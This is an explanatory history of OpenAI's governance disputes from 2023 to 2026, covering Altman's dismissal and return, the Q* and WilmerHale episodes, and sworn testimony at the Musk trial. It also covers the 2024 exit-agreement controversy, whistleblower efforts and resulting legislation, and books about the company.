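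Many employees owned shares that would lose most of their value if OpenAI collapsed, and more detail about Altman's honesty wouldn't have eased that fear. Microsoft's offer also gave them somewhere else to work. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He remembered Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Her reply is a defensible reading of a nonprofit's duties, but it was unlikely to persuade the staff.

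The board's silence probably made the reversal faster and more complete. Two or three examples that employees could check might have persuaded some of them not to sign the letter, but such examples are less likely to have kept Altman out. The board would also have struggled to produce good examples quickly, because much of its evidence was second-hand and any screenshot might have identified Murati as the source.

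### The letter about Q*

Outsiders soon began guessing why Altman had been dismissed. On the Monday after the dismissal, the magazine Fast Company ran a story suggesting that OpenAI had made a breakthrough towards AGI. *About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, complained that the story was based only on social media speculation.

Two days later, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) offered better sourcing for the theory. It reported that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. The discovery involved Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), a project whose model could solve some math problems at the level of grade-school students. Some people at OpenAI hoped that it would lead to AGI. Reuters relied on two unnamed sources, who described the letter as one item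 in a longer list of grievances. It disclosed that it had not seen the letter and could not verify what the model could do.

The Verge, a technology news site, contradicted Reuters' report the same day. Its one unnamed source said that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the dismissal. Pixel Envy noted that Reuters had two sources to The Verge's one, but that is weak evidence for Reuters' account because readers can't tell whether its sources were independent or whether either had seen the letter.

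Even the follow-up evidence was ambiguous. One of Reuters' sources said OpenAI had acknowledged Q* and the letter in a message to staff, but a company spokesperson said the message, from Murati, only alerted staff to certain news stories and didn't comment on their accuracy. After his return, Altman called the Q* story "an unfortunate leak", and BGR's *Did Sam Altman Just Confirm OpenAI's Q* AI Breakthrough?* took this as a sign that the researchers' concerns were real. The remark suggests that the project existed, but it doesn't show that any director read a letter about it. In the same interview, Murati said the dismissal had nothing to do with AI safety.

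No one who voted on the dismissal has since supported the claim that Q* helped cause it. Toner rejected the theory that a technological advance had frightened the board, and none of the three directors whose accounts are public has given Q* as a reason. A letter may well have existed, and Reuters' sources may have sincerely believed that it mattered.

### The WilmerHale review

As part of the deal, the new board commissioned an investigation. The law firm WilmerHale began work in December 2023, conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI announced that WilmerHale had found the dismissal followed a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board. It had not arisen from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors, customers or partners. WilmerHale also found that the old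 board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

The old directors had believed that removing Altman would ease OpenAI's management problems and had not expected it to destabilise the company, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Board Reappoints Altman, Adds Three New Directors After Review*. The new board declared full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman rejoined as a director. The board also announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous hotline for staff.

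The finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate his removal was narrower than it sounded, because boards can nearly always choose whether to remove a chief executive. Outsiders wanted to know whether Altman had misled the directors, and the published summary didn't answer that. A "breakdown in trust" could mean that he had lied to them or that they had wrongly come to suspect him. Bloomberg Law's headline, *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024), was more favourable to him than the finding, although the article's first sentence gave the qualification.

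Reporters also assumed that a full report existed. OODA Loop (2024), for example, wrote that WilmerHale's lawyers had submitted one and that OpenAI hadn't published it. The New Yorker's investigation two years later found that nobody had written one. If so, there was no report for an employee to leak or a court to demand, and the public had only OpenAI's description of its lawyers' findings.

Toner and McCauley responded in a joint statement: "As we told the investigators, deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be ..." Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) described this as a parting shot, but Toner soon commented further.

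### Toner's account

In an interview on the podcast The TED AI Show, released on 28 May 2024, Toner gave the first long public explanation by anyone who had voted to dismiss Altman. She said that for years he had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. Because he always had an innocent-sounding explanation, she said, the directors took a long time to see a pattern. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes her as saying that all four eventually concluded they "just couldn’t believe things that Sam was telling us".

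Toner's account was much better evidence than anything from an unnamed source, because she had attended the meetings and put her name to specific claims that OpenAI could answer. But she was also defending the most controversial decision of her career. OpenAI didn't respond to Hetzner, and it referred PYMNTS, a payments news site, to an existing statement.

Toner and McCauley had also just published an article in The Economist. "Based on our experience," they wrote, "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives." This broader claim may have mattered more for AI governance than the details about Altman. OpenAI's structure had been the leading example of a company that could restrain itself, and two people who had tried to use it were now telling lawmakers not to rely on it. It is difficult to estimate how many lawmakers the article persuaded, because Jan Leike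 had resigned and Vox had reported on the exit paperwork only days earlier, and both events supported much the same conclusion.

### Documents and sworn testimony

In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal published an excerpt from *The Optimist*, Hagey's biography of Altman. The excerpt had far more detail than earlier coverage. Six months later, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy read two sentences from it to Sutskever, who had never spoken to Hagey, during his deposition. He confirmed the first, that he had been waiting for the balance of the board to allow Altman's replacement. He denied the second, that he had expected employees to cheer the dismissal, but said he hadn't expected them to feel strongly either way.

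According to Sutskever, Hagey was right about his plans but wrong about how he expected the staff to feel. This is roughly what one would expect from a story assembled from other people's memories, since a colleague could well have known that Sutskever was waiting for his chance but could only have guessed at his expectations.

Questioned by Eddy in the deposition, Sutskever repeatedly acknowledged that he had not checked his memo's claims with the people involved. Asked why, he replied, "It didn't occur to me." He had fully believed what Murati told him. He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to particular colleagues, but he didn't know whether anyone had done so. He called the process leading to the dismissal "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

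These admissions helped OpenAI. Sutskever still had a financial interest in the company and thought it was probably paying his legal fees. But he didn't take back his central judgement. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of one disputed episode, he said no.

He also described a proposal, on the weekend after the dismissal, for the rival company Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He was very unhappy about the proposal and recalled Toner as the director who supported it most. He didn't know which side had approached the other first. The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

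On 6 April 2026, the New Yorker published a 16,000-word investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They had interviewed more than 100 people and obtained Sutskever's memos, as well as about 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and now runs Anthropic. They put the memos at about 70 pages, not 52. The most likely reason for the difference is that the lawyers counted only the exhibit about Altman, while the reporters counted everything, including the memo about Brockman.

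People had speculated for years that the memos contained a terrible secret. Farrow and Marantz found "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations" (quoted in Semafor, *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness*, 2026), but no single decisive act. Some of the episodes were trivial. For example, Altman had apparently told colleagues that he was a champion table tennis player, then turned out to be one of the worst in the office. He told the reporters that he had probably been joking.

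A pattern of this kind is hard to verify. Farrow said on WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* that Altman's unreliability was almost all that people could talk about after leaving a room with him. This is a sign of how widespread the impression was, but people who constantly discuss a man's dishonesty with one another are not independent witnesses to it, and each will tend to interpret his next ambiguous remark in light of their last conversation. The memos partly share this problem, since Murati supplied most of the screenshots and Sutskever chose which to include. Amodei's notes are useful corroboration because they cover earlier years and come from a different person, although he is now one of Altman's main competitors.

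Altman spoke to Farrow and Marantz more than a dozen times for their reporting. He acknowledged having had problems with telling people what they wanted to hear, and talked about changing over time. OpenAI disputed the significance of some episodes more than the facts. One was an internal discussion about offering AGI to rival countries, including China and Russia. Critics inside the company described a plan to sell it to the highest bidder, and some threatened to quit. The plan never went ahead. OpenAI said it was one of many ideas considered for a time, and according to Marantz, the company defended itself partly by saying it had discussed giving the technology away.

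Three weeks after the article, Musk's lawsuit went to trial in Oakland, California. Musk had co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and later started a competitor, xAI. He sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity by turning it into a business. Altman's dismissal was a side issue, but his credibility mattered to the case, and Musk's lawyers used testimony from Toner, Sutskever and Murati to attack it, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported. Toner said that the board had acted on "a pattern of behavior" involving honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, and that there was "no one single cause". Altman testified that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

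A rival's lawyers forced this testimony into the open for the rival's own purposes, so it is neither a leak nor an authorised disclosure. Its advantages are that witnesses risk prosecution if they lie and that the other side can question them. OpenAI's lawyer, for example, established how little of the memo Sutskever had checked, which no journalist had managed to do.

On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide whose account of Altman to believe. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the case. Musk's lawyer promised an appeal. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge thought an appeal might be hard to win, because the timing of the claim was a question of fact and the jury had plenty of evidence for its finding.

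### How five claims held up

Toner said in 2024 that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. At the trial, Shivon Zilis, who was also a director when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she wasn't a neutral witness. But she and Toner had no obvious reason to coordinate, and they agree on the main point, so the claim is as good as confirmed.

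In 2024 Toner charged that Altman had misled colleagues about safety reviews, and Hagey's excerpt supplied an example. In winter 2022 Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Sutskever's memo had another example, about the 2023 model GPT-4 Turbo. He wrote that Altman had lied to Murati about whether Jason Kwon, a senior company lawyer, thought the model had to go before the safety board. In his deposition, Sutskever conceded that he had never asked Kwon and didn't know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to.

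Murati's testimony restored some support for the claim about safety checks, though in a narrower form. She said under oath that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a model to skip the safety board, and when a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Her testimony is first-hand evidence of that conversation, but it doesn't prove the broader contention by Musk's lawyers that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. The narrower claim is compatible with WilmerHale's finding that the dismissal didn't arise from concerns about product safety, because the directors' complaint was that they couldn't trust what Altman told them about the checks. OpenAI's summary gave no indication that safety checks were involved.

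Altman tried to push Toner off the board. In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's, and she said that Altman then lied to other directors to get her removed. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had thought the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, had discussed her departure with Altman, and had at one point supported it. He thus confirmed the effort to remove her, but Altman was not alone in it, and there was an arguable reason for it. The claim that Altman lied to other directors rests mainly on Toner's word.

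Murati helped bring about Altman's dismissal. Mike Isaac (2024) of the New York Times reported in March that she had approached the board with concerns about Altman in the weeks before he lost his job. Murati responded with a note to staff. Gizmodo reported that Toner, in her podcast interview, said two executives had shown the board screenshots, but did not name them. Sutskever's deposition revealed that Murati's part was larger than the first reports suggested, since nearly all of his evidence came from her. Yet she testified that she had wanted Altman to remain, so it would be wrong to call her a plotter. Khaleej Times reports that she said Altman was "creating chaos", whereas Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* attributes the chaos to Musk. The Bloomberg attribution is almost certainly a mistake, because she joined OpenAI in 2018, the year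 Musk left its board.

Sutskever wrote in the memo that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour, namely creating chaos and setting people against each other. The claim had passed through at least two people before it reached Sutskever. Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, had told Murati, who told Sutskever, and Sutskever didn't check it with Lightcap. He included a similar claim about Brockman's previous job, which also came from Murati and which he also didn't check. Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, has publicly denied that it fired Altman. The memo shows that OpenAI's directors received this allegation while they were deciding Altman's future, but it is very poor evidence that the allegation is true.

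### What the 2026 disclosures changed

Musk had asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to undo OpenAI's conversion to a more conventional for-profit structure, completed in October 2025. The verdict left both men in their jobs and the new structure in place. Fortune reported that the verdict could clear the way for OpenAI to sell shares to the public.

The new board already had access to most of the evidence when it decided to keep Altman in 2024. Its lawyers had interviewed Sutskever and reviewed tens of thousands of documents. The people most inclined to act on the evidence had lost their seats in 2023. The New Yorker article and the trial made the contents of those files public, but gave the board few new reasons to reconsider.

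There is no clear sign that the disclosures moved Congress either. The legal scholar Kate Klonick ended a podcast with the two reporters, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), by asking whether any of the legal issues in their article could stop OpenAI or correct its course. The article raised possible fraud and national security concerns, which regulators could in principle take up under existing law. But its central question, whether one executive tells the truth, doesn't point to any particular bill. A legislator who believed every word of Sutskever's memo would still have to decide whether the remedy was stronger boards, compulsory safety reports or better protection for people like Murati.

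The effect on public attention was larger. A text Murati sent Altman during his brief removal from OpenAI, "Sam this is very bad", became a popular internet joke. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay and O'Brien during the trial that it wasn't looking good for anyone involved, at a time when the public already had a negative view of AI.

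## OpenAI's exit agreements and the right-to-warn letter, 2024

Several members of OpenAI's safety and policy teams left in the months after Altman's return, and almost none of them talked about leaving. When Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, his first public message was just "I resigned". The journalist Kelsey Piper soon found that one reason for the silence was a contract OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign.

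### How the agreements worked

OpenAI paid its staff largely in equity, a stake in the company that each employee earned in instalments. Once an instalment had *vested*, employees regarded it as theirs. OpenAI's shares didn't trade publicly, so staff could usually sell them only in a *tender offer*, an occasional sale that the company organised. A February 2024 tender offer valued OpenAI at $86 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024), so even a tiny stake could be worth millions.

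Departing employees received a separation letter and a release agreement. Under the letter, anyone who didn't sign the release within 60 days would lose their vested equity. The release contained a lifelong non-disparagement clause and an NDA so broad that signatories couldn't acknowledge it existed. In return, OpenAI offered only to let employees keep equity they had already earned.

In practice the deadline could be much shorter. Vox, which published Piper's reports, reviewed two cases in which the exit papers expired after seven days. When one person asked for two more weeks to study them, an OpenAI representative replied that refusing to sign "could impact your equity". A California employment lawyer told Piper that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

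One former employee still refused and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new papers, threatening instead to exclude him from future tender offers. This threat was nearly as powerful as the first, because shares are worth little to an owner who can't sell them. It also let OpenAI say truthfully that it had never taken anyone's equity.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and quit two years later because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign the company's exit agreement. On the forum LessWrong, a user called simeon_c suggested raising money to reward him, and Kokotajlo replied that the equity at stake would probably have made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* put its value at about $2 million.

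He told the forum that he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI later, though he wasn't sure what he would say or whether the sacrifice was worth it. His refusal protected only his right to express opinions. He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining, so he couldn't publish the company's secrets.

Kokotajlo certainly expected to lose his vested equity, but OpenAI later promised not to cancel any former employee's, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement, so by the company's account he kept it. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that he "gambled the money", which is more accurate than the common claim that he gave it up.

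### Six days in May

Piper's (2024) first report, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, appeared on Friday 17 May. She had read the agreement herself, and Kokotajlo had publicly confirmed what refusing it would cost, so the central claim rested on a document and a named witness. OpenAI missed her deadline, but she later added a spokesperson's statement that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people declined to sign. Her sources thought this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

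On Saturday Altman apologised on X. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said the company had never used it. "i did not know this was happening and i should have", he wrote. He added that his team had been fixing the paperwork for about a month and that any worried former employee could contact him.

Piper's second report, on Wednesday 22 May, complicated the apology. Former employees had given her the founding documents of the holding company that managed staff equity. Several passages let OpenAI cancel former employees' vested equity or stop them from selling it. Altman had signed them on 10 April 2023, and all three signatures on the page were his. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter containing the 60-day threat. In a leaked message to staff, Kwon admitted that the provision dated from 2019 and took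 the blame for how long it had gone unnoticed.

Altman may have signed the documents without reading the clauses, since chief executives sign many documents that lawyers have prepared. In that case, he approved terms governing much of his employees' pay without knowing what they were. Piper asked OpenAI how the clauses could have been included without his knowledge, and didn't get a direct answer. She found nothing that contradicted his other claim, that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's equity.

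Altman, Kwon and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, took questions from staff about the agreements at a meeting the same day. OpenAI told Piper that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from theirs, unless the clause was mutual, binding the company as well. It wrote to former employees on Thursday to tell them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes the message as promising not to cancel vested units "regardless of whether you executed the agreement".

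The changes came within six days of the exposé, and executives discussed the agreements with staff while the story was in the news. The other possible cause is the fix to the standard paperwork that Altman and Kwon said was already under way. It may well have been, though an OpenAI representative was still insisting on the seven-day deadline that spring. But that fix wouldn't have released people who had already signed. On Saturday Altman offered to help those who came to him, and by Wednesday the company was promising to contact everyone. Piper's reports therefore deserve most of the credit for the release of former staff, but perhaps only some for the new paperwork.

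### The right to warn

On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. Eleven of the signatories had worked at OpenAI. The four who still worked there all signed anonymously, which suggests they did not feel safe speaking openly, less than two weeks after the company's apology.

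The signatories argued that insiders were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account while governments lacked effective oversight. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much, because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories weren't illegal. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. Don't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and don't punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
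2. Set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Allow staff to raise concerns with the public as well as those bodies, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had just conceded most of the first request. The fourth was far more ambitious, amounting to permission to leak as a last resort. The signatories accepted that employees should first try an adequate anonymous process if one existed, but wanted them to remain free to go public until then. A company had an obvious reason to refuse, because an employee who misjudged a danger could reveal valuable secrets and the company would have promised not to punish her.

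The letter contained hardly any allegations about particular products. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article. He said some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this but later admitted that a test in India had gone ahead before OpenAI's safety board approved it. Platformer also pointed out that the signatories' confidentiality agreements might explain why they offered so little else.

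### The complaint to the SEC

The same month, one or more insiders complained to the SEC. Unlike Frances Haugen's complaints about Facebook, theirs was directly about the company's contracts. An SEC rule forbids companies from obstructing people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency. In *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, Kohn (2024), the insiders' lawyer, wrote that OpenAI's agreements clearly violated the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that created the SEC's whistleblower programme. His firm followed up on 1 July with a seven-page letter to Gary Gensler, the SEC's chairman.

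According to the letter, OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reports to the SEC. Staff also needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and had to give up the rewards the SEC pays to successful whistleblowers. If so, OpenAI's usual defence, that it had never enforced its threats, was irrelevant. Legal Dive, a trade publication for company lawyers, explained that an agreement can break the SEC's whistleblower rule simply by discouraging people from coming forward. In 2023 the SEC fined the investment firm D. E. Shaw $10 million for a confidentiality clause with no exception for whistleblowers, and fined Monolith Resources $225,000 for making departing staff waive their rewards.

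The letter reached the public through Congress. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported that whistleblowers gave a copy to the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican. His office passed it to the Washington Post, whose *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (13 July 2024) named the office as its source for the letter and quoted one of the whistleblowers anonymously. The letter became public even though the insiders had kept to the legally safer routes of a regulator and a senator.

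Kohn told the Post that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the paper couldn't establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. An SEC spokesman told Legal Dive that the agency doesn't comment on whether a whistleblower submission exists, so its silence that summer doesn't show whether it had dismissed the complaint or was pursuing it.

### The hurried tests of GPT-4o

The day before its story about the SEC complaint, the Post reported that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of GPT-4o, which it had launched four days before Piper's first report. Three unnamed sources said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to get through a new set of tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with building biological weapons, in time for the launch. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* quotes one source as saying, "We basically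 failed at the process." The Sun Journal, which reprinted the Post's story, adds that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

A representative of the team responsible for the tests largely confirmed the account, saying that the timetable had been "squeezed" into a single week and that this was "just not the best way to do it", according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*. A company spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. Both statements can be true if OpenAI completed every test in a hurry. The representative's admission is stronger evidence than the three sources' complaints because it went against the company's interest. It supports the claim that the process was poor, but not that GPT-4o was dangerous.

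The story mattered politically because OpenAI had promised the White House in July 2023 that it would test new models rigorously, and no law required it to keep that promise. The readers most likely to care were therefore in Congress, where some members had already started asking about the exit agreements.

### Letters from Congress

Five senators wrote to Altman on 22 July, citing Vox and the Post in their footnotes (Office of Sen. Brian Schatz, 2024). They asked twelve questions, including whether OpenAI would confirm that it wouldn't enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements and whether it would give up any power to keep critics out of tender offers. The question about tender offers came from Piper's reporting, since few people outside OpenAI would otherwise have known to ask it.

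Kwon replied on 31 July and promised that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual, as NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024) reported. On tender offers, he repeated that the company had never cancelled vested equity, which was not what the senators had asked.

Grassley (2024) sent a letter of his own to Altman the next day. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how many employees had sought permission to talk to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023. He wanted answers by 15 August. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) reported that his staff had already requested records twice in July and that, according to his spokesperson, OpenAI hadn't handed them over.

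OpenAI responded publicly the same day. A spokesperson said that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to go to any government agency and that the company had voided the non-disparagement terms in May. Altman posted much the same. By then OpenAI was citing the May reversal in response to almost every complaint about its contracts. The reversal didn't settle the SEC complaint, because a company can drop its ban on criticism and still require staff to ask permission before they talk to a regulator.

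A week later, Warren and Trahan (2024), a Democratic senator and a Democratic congresswoman, asked which document would prevail if OpenAI's staff handbook conflicted with an employee's contract. Kwon had told the five senators that the handbook permitted reports to government agencies, and had also told them about an anonymous "Integrity Line" introduced in March.

Their letter also shows how errors spread through official correspondence. They attributed a sentence about having "lost confidence" in OpenAI to the open letter, but it doesn't appear there. The sentence closely resembles Kokotajlo's explanation for quitting. They also relied on Reuters' doubtful story about Q* to explain Altman's dismissal.

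Grassley's letter named both Post articles as reasons for his concern, but his own office had supplied the document behind one of them. He had also campaigned against restrictive NDAs for more than a decade. The Post's coverage gave him a public occasion to press OpenAI, but the whistleblowers had persuaded him before it appeared.

### What reached the statute book

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, California's main AI safety bill of 2024, in February, before Piper published. The first version already protected employees who reported violations to the state's attorney general, so the exit agreements can't have inspired that clause. But they gave supporters a vivid argument for it. Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another signatory of the open letter, publicly criticised OpenAI for opposing the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, mainly because he thought it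 was wrong to regulate models according to their size and cost.

Wiener returned in early 2025 with SB 53, which at first consisted mostly of whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. That summer, after an expert group convened by Newsom had recommended more transparency, he added requirements for companies to publish safety information. Newsom signed the bill in September. The whistleblower clause came from SB 1047, so it also predates the leak. The events of 2024 may help explain why Wiener started with that part of the old bill, but it was also one of the least controversial parts, which was reason enough to choose it after a veto.

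The case for influence is much stronger in Congress. Saunders and Helen Toner testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in September 2024. On 15 May 2025 Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with three Republican and three Democratic co-sponsors. The background note in his office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* refers to his letter to Altman. Chris Coons, his main Democratic partner, gave AI companies' restrictive severance agreements and NDAs as the reason for the bill in his own office's *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025).

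Supporters of the bill draw the same connection. Bullock and Arnold (2025) wrote in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the controversy over the exit papers helped convince lawmakers to seek new legislation, culminating in Grassley's bill. Whistleblower Network News' *Congress Introduces "Urgently Needed" AI Whistleblower Bill* linked the bill to the open letter and the SEC complaint. These supporters had an interest in presenting the bill as a response to a famous scandal, but the sponsors' own statements support the connection. Grassley would surely have kept promoting whistleblower laws without the OpenAI controversy, but he would have had a less obvious reason to write one specifically for AI companies.

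The bill's main provisions predate the scandal. One protects people who report a "substantial and specific" danger even when no law has been broken, which addresses the main legal complaint in the open letter. Federal employees have had similar protection for decades. Another provision bars companies from making staff waive their rights under the bill by contract, which would have weakened OpenAI's agreements. The wording of this second provision closely follows a clause Congress added in 2010 to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a corporate fraud law. As Kingdon's theory would predict, the leak gave Congress a reason to apply solutions it already had.

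Congress has been slow to use them. Grassley introduced the bill almost exactly a year after Piper's first report, whereas OpenAI had changed its policy within six days. The bill went to the Senate's health and labour committee, which Grassley doesn't chair. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office. But in June 2026 *S. 1792*, on the bill tracker Legisletter, still listed the referral as the latest action. That month Grassley and Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In August, Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote.

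OpenAI could move quickly because it could change its own contracts without anyone else's agreement, and because the exposé had angered the employees it most needed to keep. Every current employee with equity might one day receive the same exit agreement. Nearly all of them had threatened to leave for Microsoft six months earlier, and a senator who delays a bill faces no comparable threat.

OpenAI conceded quickly, but the concession depended on the company keeping its promise. Bullock and Arnold pointed out in 2025 that the promise hadn't changed the law that allowed OpenAI to propose the agreements, and that any other frontier developer could draft similar ones. California's SB 53 has since restricted such agreements, but only for disclosures about the gravest risks and violations of the Act itself.

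## Books about OpenAI and Meta, 2024–2026

Several journalists were already writing books about OpenAI when the company released its former staff from their non-disparagement agreements in May 2024. Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* came out that September. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* and Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* came out on the same day in May 2025. In March 2025, Sarah Wynn-Williams published *Careless People*, a memoir of her six years at Facebook, and Meta sought to enforce the non-disparagement agreement she had signed with the company.

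Newspapers had broken many of the big stories about these companies before the books came out. But a book gives its author room to collect scattered facts so that readers notice a pattern, and to supply a *frame*, a general idea of what those facts are examples of. A bestseller may also keep its author making the same argument to audiences, interviewers and sometimes legislators for more than a year, while a newspaper reporter usually moves on within a week.

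### Three books about OpenAI

In *Supremacy*, which won the Financial Times book prize in 2024, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson follows Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the London lab DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. She argues that both men wanted to build a world-changing technology for the common good, but that corporate interests turned it into a commercial product. Andrew Hill, who runs the prize, summarises her view in Five Books' *Books by Parmy Olson* by saying that the two were "corralled".

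Olson drew on senior sources in the industry. Some of her best material concerns DeepMind's failed attempt to win more independence from Google, which she first reported for the Wall Street Journal in 2021. That article covered a dispute at one company, while her book also covers the defeat of OpenAI's board. Together, the two cases suggest that arrangements meant to restrain a lab rarely survive when the lab depends on a much larger company for money and computers.

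The word "corralled" understates the founders' responsibility. Altman sought Microsoft's money, and Hassabis chose to sell DeepMind. The Kirkus review of *Supremacy* describes a "gradual erosion of their idealism", which fits the facts better. Olson reports the founders' decisions herself, so this criticism applies only to her emphasis. *Supremacy* cannot be shown to have affected a law or company policy.

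Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, wrote a biography of Altman. She conducted more than 250 interviews, according to InCom-UAB's *The Optimist*, and Altman cooperated. She attributes much of OpenAI's history to his gift for persuading people, which he had shown long before the company existed. Publishers Weekly's *The Optimist* recounts how he narrowly kept his job at Loopt, his first start-up, in 2009 after allegations that he had helped former colleagues illegally reverse-engineer a competitor's code. Her biggest scoop was a detailed account of his dismissal from OpenAI, which the Journal excerpted in March 2025.

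The Washington Free Beacon's *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business* praises Hagey's research but calls the book premature, as Altman had predicted. That criticism is fair for a biography of a 40-year-old but less convincing for the chapters on his dismissal, because Hagey spoke to people while their memories were fairly fresh and before most of them had to testify. A lawyer later read part of her account to Ilya Sutskever during his deposition, but the book had no visible effect on policy.

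Hao did the most interviews of the three whose totals are known. C-VILLE Weekly's *Karen Hao’s new book explores the impact of artificial intelligence* reports over 300 interviews with around 260 people, along with a large collection of correspondence and documents. More than 90 of her interviewees were current or former OpenAI executives and employees, according to The Nation (2025). She also talked to data workers in Kenya and water activists in Chile. She argues that OpenAI's decision to pursue ever larger models made it, and the rivals who copied it, dependent on taking other people's data, labour, land and water.

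Hagey's excerpt had covered much of the story of the dismissal two months before Hao's book came out, although Hao's website says that the book tells it "in full for the first time". Hao did report some new details, for example that Sutskever had talked to colleagues about building a bunker before OpenAI released AGI. The most damaging factual criticism of the book concerned a figure for a data centre's water use, which she corrected in late 2025.

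The two May books may not independently confirm each other. Wikipedia's article on *Empire of AI* notes that Hao and Hagey relied on similar sources, so a story that appears in both may have come from the same person.

### What access gives and costs

Shortly before the books came out, Altman posted that OpenAI had taken part in only two of the upcoming ones. He said Hagey and Ashlee Vance were trying to get things right, and complained that some people were "intent on twisting things". He didn't name Hao, who told Mashable that OpenAI had promised for months to cooperate with her but never did.

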